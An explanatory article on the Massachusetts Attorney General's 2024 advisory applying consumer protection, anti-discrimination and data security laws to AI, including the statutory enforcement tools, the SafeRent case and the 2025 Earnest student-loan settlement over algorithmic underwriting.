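# The Massachusetts Attorney General's 2024 AI Advisory and AI Enforcement under Andrea Joy Campbell

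## The state laws behind the advisory and the Attorney General's powers

In an advisory published on April 16, 2024, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell stated that the state's existing laws on consumer protection, discrimination and data security apply to those who develop, supply or use AI, just as they do for any other product. The Attorney General's Office (AGO) took its definition of AI from a 2023 federal executive order. The definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set, including a lender's scoring model as well as a chatbot.

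The attorney general is the state's chief lawyer and law enforcement officer. Voters elect the attorney general every four years, separately from the governor. Campbell, a Democrat and former president of the Boston City Council, took office in January 2023 and won a second term in November 2026. Voters also reelected every other statewide officer, according to NewBostonPost's *Massachusetts Democrats Sweep Statewide Office Races* (2026), and the new terms begin in January.

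In the spring of 2024, the rest of the state government was mostly trying to attract the AI industry. Governor Maura Healey, Campbell's predecessor as attorney general, had created an AI task force by executive order that February and was asking the Legislature for $100 million to build an "Applied AI Hub". *As state leans in on artificial intelligence*, published by News From The States, contrasted that campaign with Campbell's warning and noted that Healey's order mentioned AI's risks only in passing. Legislators were weighing bills on deepfakes in pornography and election messages, and a Massachusetts judge had just sanctioned lawyers for filing AI-generated research with invented citations. Campbell did not oppose the governor's plans, and the AGO wrote that it encourages AI use that complies with the law.

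### Chapter 93A: the ban and what it covers

Most of the advisory is based on Chapter 93A, the Massachusetts Consumer Protection Act. Section 2 bans unfair methods of competition and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in any trade or commerce. The chapter does not define "unfair" or "deceptive". Judges take guidance from how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the federal courts interpret a nearly identical ban in the FTC Act. The Attorney General may also write regulations that interpret the state ban, provided they do not conflict with those federal interpretations.

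MCLE's *Ch. 93A Rights and Remedies* (2022), a handbook for practising lawyers, cites Massachusetts decisions from 1999 and 2004 holding that federal interpretations guide the state's courts but do not bind them. A change of policy in Washington would therefore influence a Massachusetts judge's view of a deceptive AI product but would not determine it.

Attorneys general have used the power to make regulations since at least the 1970s, and the AGO cites their rules throughout the advisory. Under one of them, 940 CMR 3.16(3), failing to comply with a statute meant to protect public health, safety or welfare also violates Chapter 93A. A company that breaks such a statute may therefore face Chapter 93A remedies as well.

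Chapter 93A applies only to conduct in "trade or commerce." The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' official model jury instruction, *Chapter 93A Consumer Protection* (2004), lists dealings that courts have excluded, including an employer's conduct toward an employee. A worker with a complaint about an employer's scheduling or monitoring software would ordinarily have to rely on another law, such as the discrimination statute described below.

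### How the Attorney General enforces it

A case usually begins with an investigation. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 6* allows an Attorney General who believes that someone has broken or is breaking the chapter to take testimony under oath and examine any relevant documents, on at least ten days' notice. Lawyers call this a civil investigative demand. The notice must identify the statute at issue and describe the documents with reasonable specificity, and it may not call for privileged material. The recipient has at most 21 days to ask a court to narrow the demand or set it aside. The AGO must keep what it receives confidential unless the company consents or a court orders otherwise for good cause, though it may use the material in court filings. In AI cases, this stage may matter more than any other, because a consumer turned down by an algorithm sees only the refusal, while the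 AGO can ask for the model's documentation, the test results and the emails about them.

The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 4* lets the Attorney General sue when she has reason to believe that a person is using, or is about to use, an unlawful practice and that a suit would serve the public interest. Except when seeking a temporary restraining order, the AGO must first give the target five days' notice and a chance to confer. It then files in the Superior Court, the state's main trial court. The judge can prohibit the practice and order the defendant to return money or property to people who lost it.

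If the defendant used a practice that it "knew or should have known" violated section 2, the judge may also impose a civil penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, payable to the state, and charge the defendant for the costs of the investigation and litigation. The AGO does not have to prove that a company knew it was breaking the law, only that it should have known. The judge can issue an injunction without meeting that condition, and anyone who then violates the injunction owes up to $10,000 per violation. The Attorney General, like private plaintiffs, has four years from the time a claim arises to bring it.

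A $5,000 penalty is trivial for a large technology company, so the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. The Massachusetts Appeals Court case *Commonwealth v. AmCan Enterprises, Inc.* (1999) concerned a firm that had mailed about 2,345,000 misleading solicitations for a yellow-pages directory with no connection to a telephone company. The Superior Court judge found at least 2,345,000 violations, in effect one for each mailing. At the current maximum of $5,000 per violation, that count would permit a penalty of more than $11.7 billion, although a judge may impose far less. A court could count violations similarly when software gives the same false assurance to every customer or applies the same unlawful rule to every applicant.

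Many investigations never reach a judgment because the chapter offers a way to settle. Under *Section 5*, the Attorney General may accept an assurance of discontinuance instead of suing. This is a written promise to stop the disputed practice, which the AGO files with the Superior Court in Suffolk County. It may include payment of investigation costs or restitution to buyers. The Attorney General can reopen the matter at any time in the public interest. If the company breaks its promise, evidence of the breach is *prima facie* evidence in any later case that it violated section 2. That evidence is sufficient unless the company rebuts it. An assurance is therefore enforceable, but it records only an allegation and an agreement, since no judge has ruled on whether the company broke the law. The AGO's July 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest took this form.

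### Private suits

At first only the Attorney General could enforce Chapter 93A. In 1969, the Legislature allowed consumers to sue on their own behalf or as a class, according to *Consumer Protection*, a chapter in a survey of that year's Massachusetts law.

The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 9* sets the present rules. An injured consumer must normally send the business a written demand 30 days before suing. A business that responds with a reasonable offer can limit what it owes to the amount of that offer. Otherwise, a consumer who wins recovers actual damages or $25, whichever is greater, plus attorney's fees. The court must double the award, and may triple it, if the violation was willful or knowing, or if the business refused in bad faith to settle. The $25 minimum is small for one person, but it could add up to a large sum in a class action over an app with a million users.

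Section 11 gives businesses a separate right to sue each other, which would cover a hospital or shop that bought an AI product because of false claims. Courts can award double or triple damages here too, for willful or knowing violations. Section 11 requires no demand letter and sets no $25 minimum for damages. The conduct must have occurred "primarily and substantially" within Massachusetts, and the defendant has the burden of showing that it did not. This requirement could be an obstacle for a Massachusetts firm suing a developer that trains, hosts and markets its model from California. The section under which the Attorney General sues has no such requirement.

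### Chapters 151B and 93H

Chapter 151B, the Massachusetts Anti-Discrimination Law, forbids discrimination in employment, housing, credit and other areas on the basis of protected characteristics such as race, sex, religion and disability. Under Section 9, a person with a grievance generally files a complaint with the state's anti-discrimination commission first and may go to court after 90 days. In housing cases, a person may sue directly. A court can award both actual and punitive damages. The AGO maintains that a violation of Chapter 151B may also be an unfair or deceptive practice under Chapter 93A, through the linking regulation.

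Disparate impact is the part of discrimination law that matters most for AI. It covers practices that look neutral but fall more heavily on a legally protected group, whatever their author intended. Suppose a lender's model has no data on race but scores people partly by how long they have lived at their current address. It approves 700 of 1,000 white applicants and 420 of 1,000 Black applicants, so a Black applicant is only 60 percent as likely to get the loan, though nobody at the lender intended to treat anyone differently. The lender can still argue that the criterion serves a legitimate business need, but showing that the model had no data on race is not a complete defence. In the advisory, the AGO relied on *Lopez v. Commonwealth*, a 2012 decision in which the state's highest court read Chapter 151B to cover practices "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

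Chapter 93H, the Massachusetts Data Security Law, covers only part of the "data privacy" named in the advisory's title. The law and its regulations require those who hold residents' personal information to safeguard it and to give notice when a breach exposes it. "Personal information" here means a name together with something like a Social Security number, a driver's license number or a financial account number. Section 6 lets the Attorney General enforce the chapter through a Chapter 93A suit. A firm that trains a model on customer records therefore has the same duty to secure them as a firm that keeps them on paper.

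### The legal force of an advisory

The AGO could have used its power under section 2 to write a regulation on AI, but it issued guidance instead. The advisory explains how the office interprets existing laws, and a judge can disagree with that interpretation. Nobody can violate the advisory itself, only the statutes and regulations it cites. The office noted that its list of unlawful practices, from false advertising to deepfake fraud, is incomplete, and that it expected to amend the document as the technology and the law develop.

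In the advisory, the AGO wrote that the listed practices "are" unfair and deceptive, but in its press release of the same day it wrote that they "may be considered" so. The National Consumer Law Center (2024), an advocacy group that supported the advisory, reprinted the release. The release's softer wording describes more accurately what guidance can do, because a court would decide a contested case.

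The advisory still matters in practice. Campbell called it "an important notice" in the press release, and Chapter 93A reserves civil penalties for those who knew or should have known they were violating it. After April 2024, a company would find it harder to argue that it had no reason to think the statute covered its AI product. The advisory also showed companies where the AGO might look. At a public discussion, Campbell said that the office had "every intention of enforcing" these laws (Bilotta, 2024, *Massachusetts Attorney General and UMass Boston Applied Ethics Center Address AI*).

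### Why an old statute can reach a new technology

The AGO cited *Nei v. Burley* (1983), a decision of the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, to support its position that Chapter 93A covers AI. In that case, a couple bought a house lot in Carlisle and found the water table so high that they had to truck in fill for the septic system. They sued the sellers and the broker and lost on every count.

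The passage the AGO quoted comes from a discussion of whether the buyers had a right to a jury on their Chapter 93A claim. Justice Nolan, writing for the court, compared such claims with older ones like fraud. A plaintiff under Chapter 93A need not prove a contract, an intent to misrepresent, or reliance on the misrepresentation. The Legislature had left the key terms undefined, pointed judges to federal interpretations and let the Attorney General add regulations. Nolan took this to suggest that the Legislature meant the terms "to grow and change with the times" and to cover wrongs that the older law did not recognise. He concluded that Chapter 93A claims were a new kind of action and carried no right to a jury.

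The AGO's best-known quotation therefore comes from an argument about procedure. It is still decent support, because the features of the statute that Nolan relied on remain, and none of them depends on what is for sale. But flexibility does not guarantee that the plaintiff wins. The buyers in *Nei* failed partly because the sellers were not engaged in trade or commerce, and partly because the broker had made no false statement and did not know that the lot would need fill. The court left open whether a broker acts unfairly by advertising a lot as "ready to go" while giving a layman accurate test results that only an expert could interpret. A similar question could easily come up with AI if a vendor supplies a glossy brochure along with a technical report that the buyer cannot understand.

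Campbell's suit against Meta over Instagram is a more recent test of how far the office can apply consumer protection law to software. The AGO alleges that Meta designed the platform to addict children and misled the public about its safety. Meta argued that the claims were barred by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that generally shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. In April 2026 the Supreme Judicial Court unanimously rejected that argument because the claims concern Meta's own conduct. It was the first state high court to consider the question, according to CP24's *Meta must face youth addiction lawsuit by Massachusetts, court rules* (2026). Goldman (2026), in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230*, attacked the ruling and suggested that the judges had reasoned toward a result they wanted. The court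 considered only the federal defence, and its ruling removed that one defence from the case, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026). The court was not asked to decide whether Instagram's design is unfair or deceptive under Chapter 93A.

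## What the advisory says about AI marketing, defects, data and bias

The four-page advisory begins by praising AI's potential. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (AGO) then argues that AI leaves ordinary buyers unusually exposed. Businesses use it in almost every part of life and often hide that they do, so people cannot realistically opt out. Most people also lack the skill and opportunity to test a system that makes decisions about them. Developers and suppliers promise that their systems are accurate and fair, yet call them a "black box" whose results they cannot explain. According to the AGO, they keep selling AI knowing that it may harm people.

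The AGO offered no figures or studies to support this account. Its "black box" argument also needs qualifying. A company can measure how often a system errs without knowing how it works, just as a drug trial can show that a medicine works before anyone understands why. A promise of accuracy conflicts with the black-box defence only if the seller has not tested the product. The AGO made roughly the same distinction when it discussed specific marketing claims.

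In January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the Biden order that supplied the AGO's definition of AI. This makes little difference, because the AGO printed the definition in full and the wording originally came from a federal statute, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The state's consumer protection regulations also apply to any "product", including intangible goods and services, so a seller would gain nothing by arguing that its scoring formula is ordinary statistics rather than AI.

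The advisory does not define "developer", "supplier" or "user", and one company can be all three. For example, a hospital might buy a model, retrain it on its patients' records and license the result to clinics. "User" seems to mean a business that applies AI to other people, since the AGO calls the people it wants to protect "consumers".

### Claims about what a system can do

Two of the six practices the AGO lists concern what sellers tell buyers. For false advertising, the AGO cited section 3.02(2) of its general consumer regulations, *940 CMR 3.00* (2014). That section bars advertising that creates a false impression of a product's quality, value or usability, among other features. A seller who uses deception to get a first meeting breaks the rule even if the buyer later learns the truth. The AGO's example was a supplier that advertises a function its system does not have.

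The AGO cited the broader section 3.05(1) for misrepresentation. It covers claims about matters such as reliability and safety, whether a seller makes them directly, by implication or by omitting relevant information. To violate the section, a claim need only tend to deceive buyers about something material. The AGO gave more examples here than anywhere else. A company may not call a system fully automated when people do part of the work. It also may not make "untested and unverified" claims that a system matches or exceeds human performance, is better than products without AI, is free from bias, resists malicious use or complies with the law.

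The phrase "untested and unverified" allows honest advertising. A company that compared its translation software with professional translators and found equal error rates could presumably advertise that result. Claims such as "free from bias" and "not susceptible to malicious use" are much harder to support, because no test can rule out every way a system might fail.

Leblanc (2024), in *Massachusetts official warns AI systems subject to consumer protection, anti-bias laws*, reported for the Associated Press (AP) that regulators also thought companies should tell consumers when they are interacting with algorithms. The AGO's list includes no such duty. The closest support is section 3.16(2) of the regulations, which the AGO did not cite. Under that section, a business violates Chapter 93A if it withholds a fact that might have led the buyer not to go ahead with the purchase. Some customers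 would probably not buy a counselling service if they knew that a chatbot wrote the replies.

The AGO's opening paragraph also cites a second set of rules, *940 CMR 5.00*, which governs the sale and repair of motor vehicles. The AGO does not rely on these rules for any of the six practices, but they could apply to a dealer who exaggerates a car's self-driving features.

### Systems that fail in use

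The AGO also listed supplying an AI system that is defective, unusable or impractical for its advertised purpose. The regulation it cited, section 3.02(4)(d), fits poorly because it is part of a rule against bait and switch, in which a seller advertises one product to sell the customer another. Under that rule, delivering a defective product is evidence that the original sale was not in good faith. A vendor that sold a faulty chatbot and had nothing else to sell could argue that the rule does not apply.

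The AGO had better support in *American Shooting Sports Council v. Attorney General*, a 1999 case about the state's handgun regulations. The Supreme Judicial Court was particularly concerned about hidden defects that an average user cannot detect or that warnings cannot adequately address. That reasoning fits software that works well in a demonstration and then fails unpredictably.

Breach of warranty is the AGO's strongest legal basis. The AGO cited *Maillet v. ATF-Davidson Co.* (1990), in which the same court wrote that a breach of warranty generally violates Chapter 93A. Under section 3.01 of the regulations, a seller's factual promise becomes an express warranty if it forms part of the basis of the bargain, even if the seller never uses the word "warranty". A merchant's goods must also be fit for their ordinary purposes. If the seller has reason to know that the buyer has a particular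 purpose and is relying on the seller's skill, the goods must suit that purpose too. The AGO's summary of this last rule refers to a supplier who "knows" the purpose and omits the buyer's reliance, but a court would start from the regulation's wording.

Under Section 3.08(2), a seller who fails to perform under a warranty also generally cannot use limiting language to reduce its liability. This could matter a great deal for AI products because software contracts often contain pages of such language.

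The AGO's example of a breach was a system that performs appropriately in testing but is not robust enough to do so in the real world. One such system would be an app that identifies skin cancer in clinic photographs but misses it in dim phone pictures.

### Fraud and breaches of other laws

The item on deepfakes, voice cloning and chatbots is fairly narrow. It covers misrepresenting audio or video of a person to trick someone else into a business transaction or into handing over personal information, so a fake video of a political candidate would not ordinarily qualify. The AGO again cited section 3.05(1), which concerns claims about a product and therefore fits a fabricated celebrity endorsement better than a cloned voice of a relative asking for money.

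People who commit such fraud are often hard to find, but the AGO suggested in a footnote that enforcers could also target those who make or sell the tools used. It quoted a 2023 blog post by Michael Atleson of the FTC, who wrote that the FTC Act can apply to them if a tool is effectively designed to deceive, even if deception is not its intended or only purpose.

The last of the six practices, failing to comply with other protective laws, is based on the linking regulation, section 3.16(3). The AGO quoted only part of that section, leaving out the requirement that the law be "intended to provide the consumers of this Commonwealth protection". A defendant could use the omitted words to argue that a workplace safety rule, for instance, protects the public but not consumers as such.

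Section 3.16(4) creates a similar link to federal consumer protection statutes, including the FTC Act. The AGO noted that the FTC treats misleading claims about AI as violations of that act, and it cited an April 2024 federal rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies.

State attorneys general can also enforce some federal laws directly. The AGO gave the example of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which requires lenders to give rejected applicants accurate and specific reasons even if an AI model made the decision. ECOA is part of the Consumer Credit Protection Act, which section 3.16(4) names, so the AGO could also try to enforce it through Chapter 93A.

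### Personal data and discrimination

The AGO covered data security in a single paragraph, which applies the duties in Chapter 93H to developers, suppliers and users. The regulations it cited require a written security program and technical measures such as access controls and encryption, but they do not settle whether a company may train a model on its customers' records. In its introduction, the AGO warned about chatbots that secretly collect sensitive information. It would probably have to use Chapter 93A's ban on deception against them.

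The AGO wrote as if Chapter 151B covered any AI system that discriminates against residents because of a protected characteristic, but the statute is narrower. Its definitions, as published by the Massachusetts Legislature, limit "unlawful practice" to the practices listed in section 4 and exempt most employers with fewer than six workers.

The list in section 4 includes employment, union membership, mortgage lending, real estate listing services and housing, according to an older print of the Massachusetts Legislature's *General Laws* (2013). Subsection 10 protects people who receive public assistance when they rent a home or seek credit services, according to the Massachusetts Commission Against Discrimination's *804 CMR 2.00*. Restaurants, hotels and malls come under a different statute, Chapter 272, according to a guide to the state's protections by GLAD Law, an LGBTQ legal organisation.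 The AGO did not cite Chapter 272, though it would be the natural law to use if a shop's face-recognition system kept turning away Black customers.

Section 4 already contains a rule about scoring formulas that is more precise than anything in the advisory. Subsection 3B lets a mortgage lender use an "empirically derived credit system" that considers age if the system is based on statistically sound data and does not mark down anyone 62 or older.

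In describing algorithmic discrimination, the AGO referred in the advisory to systems that use discriminatory inputs "and" produce discriminatory results, but wrote "and/or" in that day's press release (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2024). The difference matters in disparate impact cases, where the inputs may look neutral. The press release is closer to *Lopez v. Commonwealth*.

### An example: "bias-free" tenant screening

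Suppose a vendor sells a Worcester landlord a tool that scores rental applicants from 0 to 100, using their credit histories, debts and eviction records. The vendor advertises the tool as "bias-free" in its brochure. The vendor has tested how well the score predicts unpaid rent but has never compared scores by race. The landlord rejects everyone who scores below 60, including applicants whose government housing vouchers would pay most of the rent.

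The vendor's most obvious problem is the "bias-free" claim in its brochure, which is an untested claim of the kind on the AGO's list. Investigators could show this from the brochure and the vendor's test records, without first proving that the score discriminates. If the promise helped persuade the landlord to buy, it may also be an express warranty, and the landlord may have its own claim against the vendor. Chapter 93H would require both companies to secure the applicants' Social Security numbers. Investigators could use security plans, access logs and breach records to check whether they did.

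The landlord has a separate duty to applicants under Chapter 151B, and trusting the brochure would not by itself excuse a disparate impact. Suppose that in one year it rejected 96 of 240 Hispanic applicants (40 percent) and 60 of 400 white applicants (15 percent). Investigators would have to connect the gap to the score. They could rerun the applications without credit history. If the rejection rates became 20 percent and 14 percent, credit history would account for most of the difference. The landlord might reply that it needs credit history to avoid unpaid rent. Its payment records would help investigators test that claim, especially if they showed that low-scoring tenants with vouchers had paid reliably.

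It is harder to say whether the vendor is also liable for discrimination. A federal judge in Massachusetts considered that question nine months before the advisory, in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Kelley, 2023). The case concerned SafeRent, which scored rental applicants from 200 to 800. Two Black women with housing vouchers sued after landlords turned them down. They alleged that the score relied heavily on credit history and ignored vouchers, and that landlords could choose a minimum score but could not see or change the formula. One plaintiff, Mary Louis, had a voucher that paid about 69 percent of her rent. She offered references, but the management company told her it could not override the result.

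SafeRent argued that it did not make housing decisions. Kelley allowed the discrimination claims to proceed, taking the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, as a judge must at that stage. Even if a screening company is not one of the landlords or agents that Chapter 151B names, subsection 5 forbids anyone to aid or abet their discrimination. SafeRent also objected that the plaintiffs had no data on who was refused housing. The plaintiffs had instead cited median credit scores of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. Kelley found this enough to begin a case, partly because SafeRent kept its formula secret.

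The Chapter 93A claims failed, however. The plaintiffs argued that the score was unfair, not that SafeRent had deceived anyone, and Kelley found that they had not alleged conduct egregious enough to be unfair. A violation of Chapter 151B therefore may not automatically violate Chapter 93A, despite what the linking regulation suggests. In the invented example, the "bias-free" brochure would support a deception claim, which the SafeRent plaintiffs did not make.

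Evidence about who controls the decision can also defeat a case against a vendor. SafeRent, under its earlier name, was sued in federal court in Connecticut over a different screening product. Six days before the Massachusetts ruling, the Connecticut court found after a trial that the plaintiffs had not proved the company made housing unavailable. SafeRent later settled the Massachusetts case, so no court decided whether its score was discriminatory.

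### Reception

The AGO published the advisory with statements from supporters, including some from business. Jim Rooney, head of the Greater Boston Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the guidance and stressed that companies need to be able to apply the law predictably. Todd Kaplan of Greater Boston Legal Services said that automated decisions often unfairly denied his clients credit and homes.

The AGO chose those statements, but outside reaction was also mild. The advisory created no new duties, fees or deadlines, so businesses had little reason to fight it. Elizabeth Mahoney of the Massachusetts High Technology Council told Leblanc that ground rules were important because companies might be confused about how state and federal law apply. A CommonWealth Beacon article, carried by News From The States, compared Campbell's position on AI with her position on gambling, where she had warned of harms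 without fully opposing expansion.

The law firm Orrick's *Massachusetts Attorney General Shares Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2024), published three days after the advisory, called it the first such guidance from a state attorney general and expected others to follow. Pierce Atwood's *Massachusetts Attorney General Clarifies Position on Artificial Intelligence* also described Campbell as the first, and advised companies to test AI for bias, find out how their vendors use it and revise contracts to allocate liability. Sheppard Mullin's *Massachusetts AG Says Consumer Protection, Civil Rights, and Data Privacy Laws Apply*, in the National Law Review, found little that was surprising, since the White House and the FTC had already raised many of the same issues, but considered the clarification helpful.

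### Objections and later guidance

The advisory adds no new law, and the AGO did not claim that it did, but in several places the AGO went beyond summarising existing law. It applied a bait-and-switch rule to defective software, omitted section 3.16(3)'s reference to consumers, and described Chapter 151B more broadly than the statute's text allows. A company that followed the advisory literally might do more than the law requires, and a company that the AGO sued would probably contest those readings first.

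The complaint that the advisory's standards are vague is stronger. The AGO did not explain how much testing is enough, or how much a system's performance may drop outside the laboratory before the system is no longer robust. Existing law fills part of the gap. Under the AGO's *940 CMR 6.00*, a seller may not make a material factual claim in an advertisement without enough information to support a reasonable belief that it is true. The AGO did not cite this rule, which governs retail advertising and so may not cover a vendor that sells only to businesses. Judges also have long experience in deciding whether a product is fit for its ordinary purpose.

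Bias is harder to assess because a screening tool can make errors at the same rate for two groups and still reject one of them much more often. The AGO did not choose between error rates and rejection rates as the measure of bias. A careful vendor would therefore publish the result of a particular test instead of calling its tool "bias-free."

The AGO does not appear to have made the amendments it expected. The copy on the state's website still cites Biden's revoked order, and Law360's *Mass. AG Emerges as Key Player in Consumer Protection* (2025) still refers to the 2024 document.

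Other attorneys general followed Campbell. In December 2024, Oregon's attorney general, Ellen Rosenblum, issued guidance that also applied existing consumer protection, discrimination and data breach laws to AI. Rosenblum could also cite a comprehensive state privacy act, which lets Oregonians opt out of automated profiling for important decisions, such as those about housing and loans. The AGO complained that consumers were unable to opt out of AI, but it could not offer them a general right to do so because Massachusetts had no such act when Campbell issued her advisory.

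## The Earnest settlement: the advisory's principles applied to a lender

On July 10, 2025, the AGO announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations LLC, an Oakland, California, company that makes and refinances private student loans. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) quotes Campbell as saying the settlement would "put lenders on notice" and refers readers to the April 2024 advisory.

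The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (AGO) set out its allegations and the settlement terms in an *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denied the allegations and denied breaking any state or federal law. It settled to avoid the uncertainty of litigation, and no court ruled on the AGO's allegations.

### How Earnest made lending decisions

Earnest offered personal loans from 2014 to 2020, student loan refinancing from 2015 and new student loans from 2019. Its automated underwriting generally had three stages. In the first two, "prescreen decline" and "quick decline", Earnest applied knockout rules, minimum conditions an applicant had to meet to avoid automatic refusal. In the third, "risk score", Earnest used different models at different times to produce scores that indicated whether to approve a loan and at what interest rate.

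The first refinancing model was a scorecard, a points system in which people chose variables they thought would predict default and decided how much each should count. Applicants with higher scores got better rates.

Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a credit committee to approve any departure from the score. The AGO alleged that in practice, until 2018, individual underwriters could override the score when deciding whether to approve a loan and how to price it. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no policy on how to weigh them, and no standard way to record their reasons. An underwriter could, for example, give a discount to someone at a top law firm whose score would have meant a higher rate, on the theory that certain jobs and degrees predict a high income. In internal messages, employees discussed individual underwriters' biases and worried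 that colleagues were misapplying adjustments. According to the AGO, some applicants with similar finances received different outcomes.

The AGO alleged that these overrides were unfair or deceptive in themselves. This part of the case had little to do with AI, because a bank that used only paper files could have faced the same claim.

### The college default rate

The best-known allegation concerns the Cohort Default Rate, a US Department of Education measure of how often a college's former students default on their loans. Earnest's refinancing scorecard gave each applicant points based on this rate until September 13, 2017.

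Suppose two nurses each earn $70,000, owe $40,000 and have never missed a payment. One attended a college with a 3 percent default rate, and the other attended one with a 15 percent rate. The second nurse would get fewer points, and might pay more interest or be refused, because more of the college's other students had defaulted. If Black and Hispanic borrowers are more likely to have attended colleges with high default rates, the scorecard would penalise them more often even though it contained no data on race. The AGO alleged that Earnest's scorecard had this effect on both approvals and loan terms.

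Earnest could have argued that a college's default rate helps predict whether its graduates will repay. That defence would have depended on how much the rate improved predictions based on each applicant's income and credit history. The AGO alleged that Earnest had no firm procedure for checking whether its variables predicted default, which would have made the defence harder to support.

The AGO's evidence is also difficult to assess because the office published no approval rates, interest rates or applicant numbers by race. An outsider cannot tell whether the disparity was one percentage point or twenty. The AGO was more cautious in parts of the press release than in the assurance. It wrote in the release's opening paragraph that Earnest's models "could lead to" disparate harm, but alleged in the assurance that the default rate had "resulted in" a disparate impact.

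Earnest might also have argued that the claim was too late. It had dropped the variable almost eight years before the settlement, and the usual limit is four years. The AGO did not address the deadline in the assurance or state when its investigation began. A claim can sometimes arise later than the conduct if the people affected had no way to discover it. That is plausible for a hidden scoring input, but the AGO did not have to prove it because the case settled.

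### The green card rule

Until June 30, 2023, Earnest automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card. It applied this knockout rule at the prescreen stage, before applicants had submitted a full application and before Earnest had considered whether they could repay. Earnest refused Massachusetts applicants for all three of its products under this rule.

ECOA prohibits discrimination based on national origin but does not list immigration status. The AGO therefore alleged that the rule "created a risk" of a disparate outcome by national origin, which is a weaker claim than its allegation about the college default rate. Regulation B also lets a lender consider immigration status when assessing its rights and remedies for repayment. A lender might reasonably worry about collecting a ten-year loan from someone whose visa expires in two years. A blanket refusal is harder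 to justify on that basis, because it would treat a student on a short visa the same as a doctor who has worked steadily in the country for years.

### Inaccurate reasons for refusal

ECOA requires lenders to give their reasons in an adverse action notice. Earnest's employees chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. The AGO alleged that versions of the menu left out some of the educational variables the models used, such as the default rate, school rank and type of degree. If the real reason was missing, the employee picked another one.

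An applicant whose college had lowered her score might therefore have received a notice citing her credit history as the reason for refusal. She could have spent a year paying down a credit card and then been refused again.

Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons for denials automatically. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, Earnest sent the application to an employee, who had to work out why the underwriting model had refused it but couldn't see how the underwriting model had reached its result. The AGO gave no dates or totals for the inaccurate notices.

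This was probably the AGO's strongest claim. The office could prove it by comparing the reason in a notice with the factors that had lowered the score, without showing that Earnest treated any group worse than another. The "black box" excuse that the AGO criticised in the advisory would also fail here, because a lender has to be able to explain a refusal to write an accurate notice about it.

### Missing tests and a model that copied earlier decisions

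The AGO alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact and did not check its underwriters' decisions for discrimination. Earnest's policy required its compliance officer to receive written certification that each new underwriting criterion met the company's fair lending rules, but according to the AGO, the officer never received one.

The AGO also alleged that Earnest designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. This allegation is the most specific to machine learning, because a model trained to reproduce past approvals can learn the preferences of the people who made them. If underwriters had favoured graduates of prestigious colleges, the new model could do the same, even after Earnest had removed the default rate and restricted overrides. The AGO did not specify which years of decisions Earnest used or whether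 the new model produced a racial disparity.

The AGO connected the missing tests to Chapter 93A by arguing that Earnest had advertised its underwriting technology and that consumers reasonably expected the technology to comply with the law. This theory could apply to almost any company that promotes its software. A court might accept it where a lender had advertised its decisions as fair, but finding a promise of legal compliance in every advertisement for a fast online application would be hard to justify.

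### What Earnest agreed to do

Earnest had 30 days to pay the state the $2.5 million, which equals the maximum civil penalty for 500 violations. Campbell may use the money to compensate consumers, but the assurance does not require her to. The AGO released its own civil claims over the alleged conduct but not anyone else's, so rejected applicants and other government agencies can still sue.

Earnest may no longer use the Cohort Default Rate or school rank as an input in any AI model or process. It also had to end the automatic green card rule and may not build a model that replicates it. It may still consider immigration status during full underwriting if the law allows. The AGO also barred Earnest from asking applicants for access to their social media accounts, although this practice was not among the allegations.

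The other terms mostly concern testing and record-keeping:

- Earnest must conduct fair lending tests on its models and knockout rules every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee.
- It must keep an inventory of its underwriting models, covering the algorithms and data used to train them, their parameters, the dates they were in use and their test results.
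- For each application, it must record the inputs, the model's prediction, the decision and the price offered, along with the repayment history if the applicant took the loan. It must keep records of its underwriting decisions for four years.
- An internal oversight team must supervise this work, and employees must be able to report concerns about bias to the team without retaliation.
- Earnest must have methods for ensuring that it uses interpretable models, meaning models whose decisions people can understand, and for checking each reason in every adverse action notice.

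With these records, an investigator could rerun old applications without a suspect variable and see which decisions changed. However, the AGO did not define "interpretable", choose a measure of fairness or set a level of disparity at which Earnest must change a model. It also did not expressly require Earnest to look for an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity.

Earnest had 180 days from the filing of the assurance to review its compliance, up to 90 more days to correct any problems and another 60 days to report to the AGO. If the AGO filed the assurance on the day of the announcement, the first report was due by early June 2026. Three annual reports follow, and the AGO can request the underlying data on Massachusetts consumers. The assurance does not require anyone to publish the reports. If the AGO thinks Earnest has broken the agreement, it must raise its concerns with the company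 before going to court.

### How much the case supports the advisory

Lawyers who advise lenders took the settlement seriously. In *No AI Law?*, Metrey (2025) called it a roadmap for how regulators may expect companies to govern automated lending. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* treated it as an example of states stepping in as federal enforcement shrank.

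The settlement supports the advisory's main point, that the AGO could pursue an algorithmic lender without a new AI statute. Much of the alleged conduct took place before the advisory. Earnest had stopped using the default rate more than six years earlier and the green card rule almost ten months earlier. The AGO still alleged that Earnest knew or should have known it was acting unlawfully, which is consistent with the office's position that the advisory only explained companies' existing duties.

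The case is less informative about modern AI. The AGO defined an "Artificial Intelligence Model" to include any algorithmic tool that Earnest used for automated underwriting decisions. Its main discrimination claim concerned a scorecard with weights chosen by people, a kind of formula lenders have used for decades. Only the allegations about the copied decisions and the automatically generated reasons involve problems more typical of machine learning.

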